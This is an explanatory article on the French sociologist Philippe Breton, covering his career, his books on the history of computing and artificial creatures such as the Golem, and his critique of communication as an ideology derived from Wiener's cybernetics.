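# Philippe Breton's career and work on computing, communication and argument

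## Who is Philippe Breton, and where did Breton work?

Philippe Breton (born 1951) is a French sociologist and anthropologist of communication who has worked mostly in Strasbourg. He started out as a historian of computers and came to write mainly about speech, rhetoric and persuasion. Cybernetics links the two subjects. Breton thinks this science of the 1940s led people to see human speech as one more flow of information, and his later books on argument are largely about what that view leaves out.

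The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics between 1942 and 1948 as a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its basic pattern is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Wiener thought a similar description would fit a nervous system and much of social life. In *Les autoroutes de données* ("data highways"), a 1996 talk at Namur in Belgium, Breton reduced Wiener's outlook to two themes, entropy and communication. Entropy is the drift towards disorder. Wiener saw communication as the only way to hold back that drift, so he thought a society should organise itself around networks that carry information.

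In the same talk, Breton counted rhetoric, the craft of persuasive speech, among the oldest techniques of communication. He said that it dates from the fifth century BC, and that people long expected it to change society and even the idea of truth, until Aristotle described it as a very useful tool and nothing more. Breton asked his audience to treat the Internet the same way. If rhetoric and computing are both part of the history of communication techniques, Breton's change of subject is smaller than his list of titles suggests.

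### Training and posts

Breton comes from Béthune, a town in the north of France. *Breton, Philippe 1951-*, an entry in the German criminology database KrimDok, lists him as a sociologist and psychologist active in Strasbourg. At a computing institute in Namur, he called himself an anthropologist and thanked his hosts for taking the risk of inviting one. He explained that anthropologists care less about techniques than about how people relate to them. The labels vary because his work does, and he seems to have chosen whichever one suited his audience.

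Breton's main academic qualification is a thèse d'État, the former higher French doctorate, which was longer than an ordinary doctorate and which candidates for a professorship usually needed. The French government began to replace it in 1984, so Breton was in one of the last generations to write one. His thesis examined how far cybernetics had influenced modern society. He describes it in *L'engagement est un risque* ("commitment is a risk", 2003), an article for a journal series in which researchers drew on their own experience. By his account, only afterwards did he try to show that outside ideological concerns had overrun the information technologies of the 1940s and later, the theme of his best-known books on communication.

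In the article, Breton also explains what he thinks a thesis is for. A doctoral candidate has to take the risk of building a point of view that departs from existing work, then persuade a jury that the departure is justified. Breton considers that defence half of the work. He writes from the position of a jury member, so by 2003 he was presumably used to examining theses. He sees the doctorate as a rhetorician would, with the candidate as a speaker who has a case to make and should judge beforehand how much the audience will resist it.

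By 2000 Breton was a researcher in Strasbourg for the CNRS (Centre national de la recherche scientifique), the French national research council, which employs full-time researchers and runs laboratories jointly with universities. He gave this affiliation in *À propos du « monde solaire » d'Asimov* (2000), an article on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. In 2002 the Brazilian journal *Ciberlegenda* reprinted the Namur talk with a note in which the editors placed him at the CNRS and at a Strasbourg laboratory for the sociology of European cultures, and added that he was now concentrating on argumentation. In 2003 he gave his affiliation as "Laboratoire Cultures et sociétés en Europe", CNRS, Strasbourg 2, which was then the city's university for the humanities. The laboratory is very probably the same one under a slightly different name.

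As a CNRS researcher, Breton had no obligation to teach, which probably helps explain how much he wrote in those years. In *Philippe Breton*, his English translator, David Bade, counts eight books between 2000 and 2009.

### A young discipline

The state of the field also shaped Breton's career. The French university discipline of information and communication sciences, which includes the study of media, became an official degree subject only in 1975. According to *New Trends in French Communication Research* (Beaud and Kaufmann, 1998), the CNRS recognised research teams in the area a few years later, and these teams included sociologists, economists, linguists, historians, geographers and lawyers.

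Beaud and Kaufmann reckon that in the mid-1970s it would have been hard to find five or six recent French-language publications on media worth discussing. Translations were scarce too. Jürgen Habermas's 1962 thesis on the history of the public sphere, now a standard work, did not come out in French until 1978. By the 1990s, more than two hundred books on these subjects were appearing every year, although the market for social science publications in general had shrunk badly.

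Breton published his first book in 1987, twelve years after the discipline was officially recognized. The field still had few classics of its own, and its student numbers were growing. A researcher could write about the builders of computers, then their users, then Aristotle, and present all of it as work on communication. The students also needed textbooks, which Breton helped to provide.

Breton was not a comfortable member of the discipline, though. In the 2003 article he argues that the discipline should take back part of the old knowledge of rhetoric and fit it into a wider theory covering everything that deals with information. He also complains that the CNRS, his own employer, used the name "information and communication sciences" for work that belonged to engineering, and that this work carried a deeply anti-humanist ideology, often without the people involved noticing. At the French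 communication society's congress that year, he got the impression that colleagues wanted to reduce the field to a kind of ergonomics in the service of new technology, though he allows that he may have misunderstood. He describes the risk of saying such things as institutional but does not elaborate.

### Public work

Jean-Marie Le Pen, the leader of the far-right Front National, reached the second round of the French presidential election in 2002. After the election, Breton organised what he called civic argument workshops for people who wanted to learn how to hold a difficult conversation with Front National voters. He ran them as a private individual but advertised his university expertise. He is open about his political purpose, which was to reduce the influence of the far right without stigmatising the sympathisers who had absorbed the least of its ideology. He admits that someone in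 this position is hard to tell apart from the rhetor of antiquity, who taught persuasion to anyone who asked.

Breton is fairly strict about what researchers may do in public. He thinks that the human sciences produce two kinds of knowledge, descriptions (such as the statistics of inequality in France) and interpretations (such as the causes of that inequality), and that researchers who address outsiders must make clear which kind they are presenting. He also thinks that researchers' expertise no longer counts when they act simply as citizens. His example is an excellent professor of communication who expects to become president of the fishing club for that reason.

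The workshops fit closely with *Argumenter en situation difficile* (2004), a short practical book on facing hostile audiences, racist remarks, harassment and physical aggression. In 2003 Breton was already calling his speciality "argument in a difficult situation", so the book and the workshops probably grew out of the same effort. He also wrote a blog on argumentation on the website of the newspaper *Le Monde*.

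### Co-authors

Breton wrote a third of his books with other people, and the partners changed with the subject.

Breton's most important collaborator has been Serge Proulx (born 1945), a communication scholar from Montreal whom he calls a friend. The two men published *L'explosion de la communication*, now a standard textbook, in Paris and Montreal in 1989, with a subtitle announcing the birth of a new ideology. They completely rewrote it for a 2002 edition. By the fourth edition, *L'explosion de la communication* (2012), it was part of a textbook series and had a much milder subtitle, an introduction to the theories and practices of communication. In a review in the journal *Hermès*, *Philippe Breton, L'Utopie de la communication* (1994), the reviewer traces Breton's sharpest attack on the field's ideas, his own *L'utopie de la communication* (1992), to the research he did with Proulx for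 the first version of their book.

Breton wrote *Les technosciences en question* (1989), on how science and technology were intertwined in the twentieth century, with the philosophers Frank Tinland and Alain-Marc Rieu. He also worked with Éric Heilmann and Ghislaine Dufourd on two books for the educational publisher Hachette. *L'option informatique au lycée* (1990) was for the optional computing course in French upper secondary schools, and *Pour comprendre l'informatique* (1992) was a general introduction to computing. In these books Breton explained how computers work, to teenagers among others, in the same years as he was criticising what people believed about computers.

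Breton and Gilles Gauthier, a communication scholar at Université Laval in Quebec, wrote *Histoire des théories de l'argumentation* (2000), a brief history of theories of argument from antiquity onwards.

The last co-author, David Le Breton (born 1953), is often confused with Philippe Breton because their surnames are nearly identical and they work in the same city and broad discipline. He is a professor of sociology and anthropology at the University of Strasbourg, and Monoskop's *David Le Breton* also links him to the laboratory Cultures and Societies in Europe, which Philippe Breton gave as his affiliation in 2003. He studies the human body, especially the risks people take with it, according to La Vie des idées' *David Le Breton*. He, not Philippe Breton, wrote *Anthropologie du corps et modernité* (1990). The two wrote one book together, *Le silence et la parole contre les excès de la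 communication* (2009), on silence and speech as defences against too much communication.

### Books, prizes and translations

Bade lists eighteen books by Breton from 1987 to 2009, twelve of them published by La Découverte in Paris. The early ones are about computing: *Une histoire de l'informatique* (1987), on the history of the field; *La tribu informatique* (1990), on the people who used computers early and intensively; and *À l'image de l'homme* (1995), on artificial creatures from the Golem of Jewish legend to virtual beings. Breton then turned to speech with *L'argumentation dans la communication* (1996), a short introduction, and *La parole manipulée* (1997), on manipulation in politics, advertising and elsewhere. He returned to technology in *Le culte de l'Internet* (2000).

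Breton's later books are nearly all about speech and its place in public life. *Éloge de la parole* (2003) is a defence of speech, *L'incompétence démocratique* (2006) attributes discontent with politics to a crisis of speech, and *Convaincre sans manipuler* (2008) is a guide to arguing. The exception is *Les refusants* (2009), about people who refuse to become executioners.

Bade dates *L'utopie de la communication* to 1990, but French library catalogues and the *Hermès* reviewer give 1992. Bade dates *La parole manipulée* to 1998, while the catalogues give 1997.

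| Year | Book | Title in English | Written with | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | *Une histoire de l'informatique* | A history of computing | | 1988: jury prize, Association française des informaticiens |
| 1989 | *L'explosion de la communication* | The explosion of communication | Serge Proulx | |
| 1990 | *La tribu informatique* | The computing tribe | | 1991: grand prize for computing literature |
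| 1992 | *L'utopie de la communication* | The utopia of communication | | |
| 1995 | *À l'image de l'homme* | In the image of man | | |
| 1996 | *L'argumentation dans la communication* | Argumentation in communication | | |
| 1997 | *La parole manipulée* | Manipulated speech | | 1998: moral and political philosophy prize, Académie des sciences morales et politiques |
| 2000 | *Histoire des théories de l'argumentation* | A history of theories of argumentation | Gilles Gauthier | |
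| 2000 | *Le culte de l'Internet* | The cult of the Internet | | |
| 2003 | *Éloge de la parole* | In praise of speech | | |
| 2004 | *Argumenter en situation difficile* | Arguing in difficult situations | | |
| 2008 | *Convaincre sans manipuler* | Convincing without manipulating | | |
| 2009 | *Le silence et la parole* | Silence and speech | David Le Breton | |

The information about the prizes comes from Bade, a translator and admirer who may have translated the names a little loosely. The awarding bodies match Breton's change of subject quite well. An association of computing professionals honoured the first book, and ten years later a national academy of moral and political sciences gave the award.

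Breton's books on argument seem to have stayed in print the longest in France. La Découverte issued *La parole manipulée* as a paperback in 2000 and had reprinted it ten times by 2016. *L'argumentation dans la communication* reached its fifth edition that year.

Publishers abroad released Breton's work in Arabic, Greek, Hungarian, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Serbian, Spanish and Vietnamese before any of his books appeared in English. The first in English was *Le culte de l'Internet*, which Litwin Books, a small American press, published in March 2011 as *The Culture of the Internet and the Internet as Cult*. Bade had found the French original when it arrived in his library in 2000, and then ordered everything else Breton had published. He could find only three reviews of Breton's books in English-language periodicals. In one, the historian of science I. Bernard Cohen dismissed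 Breton's history of computing because he had expected more about machines and less about the opinions of the people who built them.

Breton wrote the book during the Internet boom to intervene in an ongoing debate. English readers received it a decade later, after the crash of the early 2000s. In the introduction to Litwin Books' *The Culture of the Internet and the Internet as Cult*, Ronald Day of Indiana University treats the book partly as a record of how absurd the enthusiasm for the Internet had been, and partly as a reason to ask how much of that enthusiasm remained.

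## What did Breton find in the history of computing?

In the three books on computing that he wrote alone before 2000, Breton paid more attention to the people who built and used computers than to the machines. *Histoire de l'informatique* (1987) deals with the aims of the builders, *La tribu informatique* (1990) with the early enthusiasts, and *À l'image de l'homme* (1995) with the much older wish to make an artificial human being. His main conclusion is that some of the best-known pioneers of the 1940s were really asking what a human being is, and that their answer was a being that exchanges information.

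### A history of aims

In the 1987 history, Breton starts with ancient dreams of fantastic creatures, ends with the computers of his own day, and discusses the social and ethical risks. He wrote for newcomers worried about the new technology and for specialists who had given little thought to their own place in society. Around this time he was teaching the history of computing at Strasbourg 2 and doing research at Louis Pasteur University, the city's science university.

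People often divide the history of computers by component. Vacuum tubes, glass valves that switch electric currents, gave way to transistors from about 1956, then to integrated circuits in the 1960s and microprocessors from 1971. *Histoire de l'informatique* (Régnier, 2010), slides for a university course in Toulouse, gives this chronology but also divides the same years into three kinds of computing, according to who worked with computers and what they hoped for. Régnier doesn't credit this division to anyone, but it is very probably Breton's, since his history is the only book in the bibliography.

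| Period | Who worked on computers | Who used them | What they hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s and 1950s | Small groups of electronics engineers, mathematicians, neurophysiologists and anthropologists | The armed forces, through university laboratories | A small-scale model of intelligent human behaviour |
| 1960s and 1970s | A growing number of experts in information | Companies | Automatic management, with machines taking the decisions |
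| From the 1970s | Specialists close to the users, and amateurs | Private individuals | "Computers for the people" and a decentralised society |

The two chronologies only partly agree. Integrated circuits made computers smaller and cheaper during the 1960s, but large organisations went on using them for much the same purposes, so a history based on aims would record little change. A new component, the microprocessor, then made the third hope possible, since few private individuals could have bought a computer without it. Aims therefore cannot explain the whole sequence.

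Régnier also notes two changes in public feeling that a list of components would not explain. In the 1960s and 1970s people came to see computing as a threat, because central systems kept files on individuals and because machines might replace workers. Later the computer became an aid to workers, and the fear subsided.

The best example of an idea shaping a machine is John von Neumann's choice of vacuum tubes for computers. Von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born mathematician, and the standard computer design is still named after him. Collet (2008), a specialist on gender and computing, follows Breton on this point in the paper *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*. In this account, von Neumann wanted to reproduce the brain, whose basic component is the neuron. A neuron either sends an impulse or does not, and a vacuum tube behaves in a similar way, at high speed. He chose tubes for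 this resemblance, against the advice of engineers who found them unreliable.

It is doubtful that the comparison with the brain decided the computer's components. British codebreakers were already using tubes in 1943, and the designers of the ENIAC, an American military calculator, had chosen them before von Neumann joined the project. Speed was a sufficient reason to use tubes. Régnier gives about 330 multiplications a second for the ENIAC, against one a second for an IBM relay calculator of 1935. The brain certainly did influence how von Neumann thought about computers, and Collet points out that in 1945 he was trying to describe the brain as a system for handling information.

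Breton also explained the computer through its mechanisms, without reference to anyone's beliefs about human nature. *Some Historical Remarks* (Breton, 1990) traced the computer's power to two older traditions of automatic machinery, regulation and programming. Regulation works by feedback, as in James Watt's governor for steam engines (1788). In programming, a machine follows instructions prepared in advance, as in Falcon's loom of 1728, which read holes in a wooden board. Breton thinks that the computer combines the two, giving its users control over events in space and time, and that its first major applications, notably the military ones, depended on this control.

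### Cohen's review and Bade's reply

I. Bernard Cohen reviewed Breton's history of computing in *Technology and Culture* in 1990, along with two other books on the subject. He complained that Breton had written about the builders' opinions instead of their machines. According to Bade, Cohen said little about Breton's book, and none of it was favourable. Bade replies that Cohen recognised the work of a philosopher and wanted nothing to do with philosophy.

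Bade has a point. Circuit details would not explain why neurophysiologists and anthropologists took part in early computing, or why the public feared computers in one decade and bought them in the next. Objecting to a book's subject is also different from judging its quality.

But Cohen was entitled to expect a book with this title to discuss machines. His complaint is more than a matter of taste, because only the technical record can settle whether a belief led an engineer to choose one component over another. In the case of von Neumann's tubes, the record counts against Breton's claim. Bade defends Breton's choice of subject but does not show that Breton was right about it.

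### The computing tribe

In *La tribu informatique*, Breton (1990) turned from the people who built computers to the people who used them. The book is subtitled as an inquiry into a modern passion, and Bade describes it as an anthropological study of early computer users and their relationship to their machines. Anthropologists use "tribe" for people who share customs and loyalties, so the computing tribe would presumably include a teenager who programs all night but not an accountant who uses a computer all day because the firm bought one.

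Breton writes that ordinary literature is a game played within the rules of social life as we know it, and that these rules are stricter than they look. Brija (2025) quotes this remark in *L’intelligence artificielle comme figure de l’imaginaire littéraire dans Fantasia* to distinguish realistic stories about AI from futuristic ones. Science fiction differs from ordinary literature in that its authors can change these rules.

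Collet quotes the American computer scientist Alan Kay, who said that ordinary scientists are given a world and look for its rules, while programmers give the computer rules and it creates the world. She adds that a programmer can play at being God in that world. This may partly explain why people became so attached to rather limited machines.

Breton offers another explanation for the passion for computers in *À l'image de l'homme*, in a passage that Bourque (2006) reproduces in *Pour une anthropologie de la cybernétique*. He starts from an observation by Sherry Turkle, an American scholar who studied computer users, that people at a computer end up unsure where the inside stops and the outside begins. Breton calls this a hallucination, but a fairly realistic one, because the machine's makers really have represented a human being in it, if indirectly. On this view, the passion for computers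 is partly an attachment to a human likeness. The idea is attractive but hard to test. Violinists also describe losing the boundary between themselves and their instrument, although a violin contains no representation of a person.

### Creatures in the image of their makers

The 1995 book covers a much longer period. Breton finds stories about artificial creatures, beings that humans make in their own image, in almost every culture. He points out that the makers use ordinary materials. The Golem of Jewish legend is clay, Pinocchio is wood, and Galatea, the statue that the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with, is ivory. Something other than the material must therefore make each creature special. People who imagine such a creature give it what they consider essential to a human being, so each creature is evidence of how those people saw themselves.

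The techniques change with the period. In Collet's version of the history, statues and clay figures give way to clockwork automata, then to corpses that doctors revive, and in the twentieth century to electrical machines such as the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. HAL 9000, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no human body, but readers still recognise it as one of these creatures, so by then a mind was apparently enough. Virtual creatures, the last in Breton's series, exist only as data.

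Breton thinks the computer pioneers prepared the way for this step. In his view, Alan Turing and von Neumann wanted to know what a human being is before they asked what an artificial brain would be. They and Wiener came to see people as informational beings whose essential qualities could be transferred to a machine.

Turing was a British mathematician who helped break German codes in the Second World War. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a machine could not equal a brain, since it would feel nothing and would not experience its own knowledge. Breton sums up the opposing position as the view that it doesn't matter whether the machine thinks, as long as it behaves as if it did. He overstates Turing's view when he presents Turing as believing that if you strip the skins off a man to find the real being, you find nothing. In his 1950 article on machine intelligence, Turing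 asks whether peeling away one mechanical layer after another would ever lead us to a "real" mind, or only to a last skin with nothing in it, and he says that he is not offering a convincing argument.

Wiener fits Breton's description better. In 1943 he and his colleagues proposed to ignore what an object is made of and study only its exchanges with its surroundings. Collet gives the example of an artificial cat made in a laboratory. If it behaved exactly like a cat with two cat parents, Wiener would put both in the same class, because both would match the same model of cat behaviour. Living things and machines would then differ only in how complex their behaviour is. Wiener later made a similar point using Galatea. As a statue she is a "pictorial" image of a woman, and once the goddess Aphrodite brings her to life she is an "operative" image, which does what a woman does. Breton concludes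 that cybernetics replaced the mystery of how humans differ from machines with the idea that the natural and the artificial do not differ at all.

According to Breton, von Neumann believed that reasoning really takes place in memory, where movements of information produce conscious thought. Collet notes that von Neumann could recite a text years after reading it once, and she suspects that the brain he wanted to build was his own. She also points out that his reasoning was circular. He admitted that a memory in the nervous system was conjecture, but thought that experience with computers supported it, even though the computer was supposed to be a copy of the brain. This is good support for Breton, perhaps the best there is. But Collet also reports that von Neumann decided the brain was so complex that the best description of it was the brain itself, and that mathematics probably couldn't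 describe it adequately, which would be an odd conclusion for someone who had simply reduced people to information.

### The Golem beside the computer

In the best-known version of the Golem legend, Rabbi Loew of Prague shapes a man out of clay to defend the Jews of the ghetto against their attackers. He writes *emet*, "truth", on its forehead and puts a paper with the name of God in its mouth. Every Sabbath he takes the paper out so that the Golem can rest. One Friday he forgets, the Golem runs wild, and the rabbi has to tear the paper from its mouth to stop it.

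In an older story, the prophet Jeremiah and his son create a man by combining letters of the alphabet. The man has the words "God is truth" on his face. He scratches out the first letter of *emet* ("truth"), which leaves *met* ("dead"), and warns his makers that people will now take them for the only gods. They destroy him by writing the alphabet backwards.

Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, compared these creatures with a computer on 17 June 1965. Haim Pekeris had built the machine at Rehovot in Israel, and Scholem had suggested calling it Golem Aleph, or Golem number one. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem gave the inauguration speech. Scholem pointed out that both Golems acted through a system of signs. The old one depended on the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet and was set going by the name of God, while the new one depended on the digits zero and one.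 Neither could speak or show the spontaneous intelligence that speech reveals, and Scholem hoped that the one at Rehovot would not escape and cause destruction.

Breton's approach suggests a further comparison, between the Golem and the computer, that a history of components would miss. The Golem's makers gave it a body, strength and obedience, but they could not give it speech or a soul, because only God could. This implies that they thought speech and a soul make a person. The computer pioneers did nearly the reverse. They left out the body and kept the use of signs, and Turing proposed to judge a machine by a written conversation. Engineers hoped to reproduce language first, though the Golem's makers had thought no human could supply it.

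The dates give little support to the idea that the Golem legend influenced engineers. Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of the Prague Golem in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), sixteen years after he published *Cybernetics*. A historian proposed the name Golem for the computer at Rehovot, which someone else had built. The most promising earlier link is Theodore von Kármán, who advised the young von Neumann on his studies and was proud of his descent from Rabbi Loew. Von Neumann could therefore have heard the story, but this does not show that he had it in mind when he worked on computers.

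The Prague legend is also more recent than it seems. Rabbi Loew died in 1609, but Collet reports that people began to credit him with a Golem only in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, and that the most famous version dates from the early nineteenth, around the time of Charles Babbage's first plans for a calculating machine. In the early twentieth century a Polish rabbi, Judel Rosenberg, added forged documents about Loew's miracles. Later storytellers are therefore partly responsible for the idea of a direct line from an ancient Golem to the computer.

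Breton's choice of pioneers also weakens his argument, which holds up quite well for three influential thinkers, Wiener, Turing and von Neumann, but much less well for the profession. All three wrote about minds and brains, so anyone who looks for a theory of human nature in early computing will find it in their work. Collet herself warns that many other people helped create the computer, among them Konrad Zuse, Howard Aiken, Grace Hopper and the ENIAC's designers, John Eckert and John Mauchly. Wiener, by contrast, worked only on paper. The armed forces wanted ballistic calculations and broken codes, and an engineer could provide both without any opinion about what a human being is.

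Some people may also have told the story because it was useful. *Le sismographe et l'automate* (Coulombe, 2007) quotes Breton's remark that advertisers of AI and laboratories seeking money put much of their effort into blurring the line between what exists and what they plan. If Breton is right, an artificial human in a laboratory's publicity may reflect its need for funds more than its engineers' reasons for joining.

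The Golem legend gives no information about what a machine can do. Scholem was right that Pekeris's computer could not speak, but anyone could have found that out by examining the computer. Today's chatbots converse fluently, even though the Golem of the legend is mute. Similarly, even if Turing's idea of a human being was too limited, a machine built on it might still be able to think. Breton's argument is about the people who make the machines, and judging the machines themselves requires testing them.

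### Later readers

Collet draws heavily on the 1995 book. She divides artificial creatures into magical and Promethean ones, after Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. The maker of a magical creature, such as Pygmalion or Geppetto, produces only a statue or a puppet and wishes that it would live. A miracle brings it to life, and the story ends well. The maker of a Promethean creature sets out to seize the secret of life, loses control, and usually comes to a bad end. Collet places the Golem in this group.

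The division improves on Breton's list because it separates stories that he puts side by side and explains why some of them are warnings. But the Golem doesn't fit it well. Rabbi Loew wants to defend his community and draws his power from God's name, and in most versions he stops the creature in time. Jeremiah and his son listen to the warning and undo their work before anything goes wrong.

Collet also adds that the makers are always men, who find a way to create a new being without women. She returned to this after the arrival of ChatGPT in *De l'argile au code* (Collet, 2023), where she finds the same wish to create without women in Turing, who joked in 1950 that one might require all the engineers on a thinking machine to be of the same sex. A plainer explanation of the joke is that Turing was looking for a definition of "machine" that would exclude people born in the usual way. He dropped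 the requirement because someone might one day grow a whole person from a single cell. Collet's general observation about the stories is still a good one, because it does not depend on Turing.

Bourque applies Breton's ideas to *Neuromancer* (1984), William Gibson's novel about hackers. One of its characters is a dead man whose skills and memories survive on a cartridge. When the hero asks whether he is sentient, the dead man says he feels sentient but is only a batch of stored memory. Bourque connects this exchange with Breton's account of machines that behave as if they thought, and suggests that the old pair of body and mind has become a trio of body, mind and machine. He draws on both Philippe Breton and David Le Breton, and distinguishes between them.

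Coulombe is more interested in artists. His main example is a 1997 performance in Austria in which a computer with a synthetic voice sent currents through electrodes on Arthur Elsenaar's face, first to produce familiar expressions such as sadness and then to invent new ones, which looked ridiculous. Coulombe thinks such works expose the desires behind a technology, and Breton tries to do something similar with legends.

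Brija's 2025 article is about *Fantasia* (2024), Laura Sibony's collection of stories about AI. Brija finds the Golem, the double and Prometheus in the stories, and reads AI as a mirror in which people see their own fears and wishes. In one story, Čapek and his brother imagine robots that take over all exhausting work, and wonder what will remain of human beings who no longer suffer. This is very close to the argument of *À l'image de l'homme*, but Brija cites *La tribu informatique* instead, for the remark about ordinary literature. The idea that artificial creatures reflect their makers seems to have become commonplace. Breton does not appear to have published anything about AI since 2022.

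## Why does Breton call communication an ideology?

Breton thinks the computer pioneers' idea of a human being spread to nearly everyone, which gives his account of them interest beyond the history of science. He traced that spread in his thesis, and in his later books he argues that ideological aims from outside soon took over the new information technologies. In 2003 he credited Lucien Sfez, a French political scientist, with showing that communication had become an ideology in public life. Breton wanted his own discipline to rid itself of that ideology.

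"Ideology" here means, roughly, a set of beliefs about how people should live together that its holders take for fact. Breton applies the term to the belief that a society improves as more messages pass through it, not to technology such as telephone networks. He calls this belief the utopia of communication.

### The argument of *L'utopie de la communication*

Breton made the case at length in 1992, in an essay of 151 pages that Breton subtitled "the emergence of the 'man without interior'". The outlook he attributes to Wiener goes roughly like this:

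1. Everything drifts towards disorder, including societies. In the 1940s, the disorder Wiener had in mind was war and totalitarian government.
2. Information works against disorder. A system that receives news of its own errors can correct them, as a thermostat does.
3. Messages therefore hold a society together. In Breton's paraphrase, Wiener thought that a society is entirely contained in the messages that circulate within it.
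4. Anything that blocks messages does harm, especially secrecy. Networks should replace the institutions that traditionally regulate society, starting with the state.
5. What matters most in a human being is the ability to communicate.

The second step is the doubtful one. An army with good information also corrects its errors, and it kills more people as a result. Wiener knew this, since his work on feedback grew out of research on aiming anti-aircraft guns.

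Breton also explains why people who had never heard of entropy came to share this outlook. *Lectures*, Badir's (1994) review in *Hermès*, sets out his three causes. The war had discredited the values of the nineteenth century, and its crimes seemed possible only because the perpetrators had hidden them, so openness became a "post-traumatic" value. Wiener's theory gave this value scientific backing. Then new communication technology spread so quickly that an open society looked achievable. *Clairvoyance et vacuité*, Grundy's (2011) essay on American fiction, quotes Breton calling the result a "framework value", which people adopted as an alternative to barbarism.

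The "man without interior" can be understood only by contrast with an older picture of the individual. In his article on Asimov, Breton dates that picture to Hellenistic Greece, where people began to think of each individual as having an inner consciousness that belonged to nobody else. Stoicism strengthened the idea, and so did Christianity, in which the believer is alone before God. Breton thinks that even Freud's unconscious belongs to this tradition. Wiener's human being has no such interior, so a complete record of the messages a person received and sent would leave out nothing important.

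There was a humane reason for describing people this way. Grundy reports that Breton recognizes that the new picture detached human beings from their biological bodies and so left racism without a basis. But Breton objects that if communicating is good whatever the content, all messages come to seem equally valid. People who find this disorienting turn to movements that offer simple answers and someone to exclude, so a belief that was supposed to prevent barbarism would help to bring it back.

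Badir finds the book persuasive but complains that it explains both a claim and its opposite. Breton says that modern people no longer live by convictions, but also that they turn to ideologies of exclusion because these offer firm convictions. Breton could reply that the man without interior is an ideal, and that real people still need something to believe in. That would remove the contradiction, but it would also mean that the utopia influences people less than the book suggests.

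### How much of this goes back to Wiener?

The argument is weakest where it moves from one mathematician's writings to the values of a whole society. Martin (2014), in *Norbert Wiener*, reread Wiener's main books and found him worried, with few utopian hopes. Wiener expected businesses to turn information into merchandise and automation to cause an unprecedented economic crisis. He feared that soldiers would hand over atomic weapons to machines whose actions nobody could reverse. His ideal was a society without hierarchy in which information circulated freely, and he thought small communities corrected their mistakes better than large ones. But he wrote little about this ideal because he thought it unlikely.

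Martin concludes that Wiener was a pragmatist, but this damages Breton's argument less than it seems to, since someone can describe a desirable society and still expect a worse one. More importantly, she reports that digital activists almost never claim Wiener as a source, and that they tend to act first and work out their ideals afterwards. Breton had said in his Namur talk that Internet users, hackers and Steve Jobs all looked back to Wiener, but he quoted none of them on the subject. Martin accepts, though, that the activists took up ideas found in Wiener, such as free access to information.

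Breton suggests two other routes, the social sciences and science fiction. Céline Lafontaine traces the first in *L'empire cybernétique*, but her book is not a fully independent check, because *L'effacement des frontières de l'intériorité*, a 2005 review in the magazine *Spirale*, places it in direct continuation of Breton's. On the second, Breton says that some surveys found science fiction to be the most widely read genre among computing people, and he treats Asimov as a writer who turned Wiener's ideas into stories.

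Another possible source of the ideology is Saint-Simonianism. Musso (2000), in *Le cyberespace, figure de l'utopie technologique réticulaire*, treats cyberspace as a utopia of networks. In earlier work he connected such ideas with the Saint-Simonians, nineteenth-century French reformers who hoped that railways, canals and banks would unite humanity. If people already had faith in networks by 1830, Wiener didn't invent it. Breton partly accepts this, saying that the Saint-Simonian ideal and economic liberalism soon caught up with cybernetics, which was originally hostile to the free market.

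The history of the machines also gives Breton's argument little support. He told his Namur audience that Wiener's model of society came first and the technology to implement it came later. Yet he also names SAGE, the secret American air-defence network of the 1950s, as the ancestor of the Internet. The people who paid for SAGE wanted to detect Soviet bombers, and Wiener had by then refused to work for the military. Breton shows quite convincingly that later enthusiasts sounded like Wiener, but not that they got their ideas from him.

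Breton continued to trace new slogans to the same source. According to Martin, he thought in 2002 that talk of an "information society" had been declining since about 2000. *La « société de la connaissance »* (2005) argues that "knowledge society" had replaced "communication society" without changing the original meaning. Both claims may be true, but a theory that treats a slogan's decline and its replacement as the same development is difficult to test.

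### The textbook with Proulx

The cover of Breton and Proulx's 1989 textbook, *L'explosion de la communication*, already announced the birth of a new ideology. Saint-Jean (1989), in *Philippe Breton et Serge Proulx, L'Explosion de la communication*, describes the book's four-part history, from Sumerian writing to the computer. Breton and Proulx point out that writing and computing, five thousand years apart, both began as aids to calculation and soon became ways of circulating ideas. In the modern period they describe an interplay between a culture of argument and a culture of *évidence*, the French word for what is too obvious to need arguing. The new ideology grew up as media, telecommunications and computing were converging on digital technology. It is the belief that Western societies depend on information and communication for their organisation and even their survival.

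Saint-Jean admired the book and rightly predicted that it would end up on course lists. She also noticed that some chapter summaries went further than the chapters. Badir made a similar remark about the 1992 essay, which he found took shortcuts on the least explored topics.

The subtitle of the 2002 edition, "at the dawn of the twenty-first century", no longer mentioned an ideology. By the 2005 printing, Breton and Proulx had expanded the book from 286 pages to 382.

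Breton singles out one change in the 2002 edition, a distinction between "social theories" and "technical theories" of communication. Social theories, which would include Breton's own theory of the utopia, seem to be about what communication does to a society and what is at stake in it. Technical theories are about how people inform, express themselves and argue, so they cover a lawyer's speech as well as a computer network.

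Breton wanted the information and communication sciences to concentrate on technical theories and leave part of the debate about society to the other human sciences. He called this a real risk. Colleagues who had spent their careers on the social effects of the media would be told that part of their subject belonged to other disciplines. The proposal is also somewhat at odds with Breton's own best-known books, which are mostly social theory in this sense. But it fits his wish to free the discipline from ideology, because a researcher can study how people argue without believing that more communication is always better.

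### The Internet as a cult

By the mid-1990s politicians were making the promises Breton had attributed to Wiener. In January 1994 US Vice-President Al Gore said the new networks would entertain, inform, educate, promote democracy, save lives and create jobs. Breton told his audience in Namur that such a list would alarm him if he were an engineer. He thought people who expect technology to change society excuse themselves from changing it through politics, so talk about machines that sounds very modern can have a conservative effect.

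This is probably Breton's best argument against the ideology, and it doesn't depend on Wiener. But Gore is an awkward example, because for him technology was part of politics. As a senator he had sponsored the 1991 law that funded high-speed research networks.

Breton extends the criticism in *Le culte de l'Internet* (2000). In *Three attitudes toward the Internet*, an extract from the English translation, he sorts people into militants who want "the Internet for everything", technophobes who reject all technology, and those who think rational use of the Internet may bring progress under certain conditions. He puts himself in the last group, which he considers the least developed. He thinks the militants are the majority and often cannot imagine any other position. He gives no figures in the extract, and many people who used the Internet in 2000 presumably had no general view of it.

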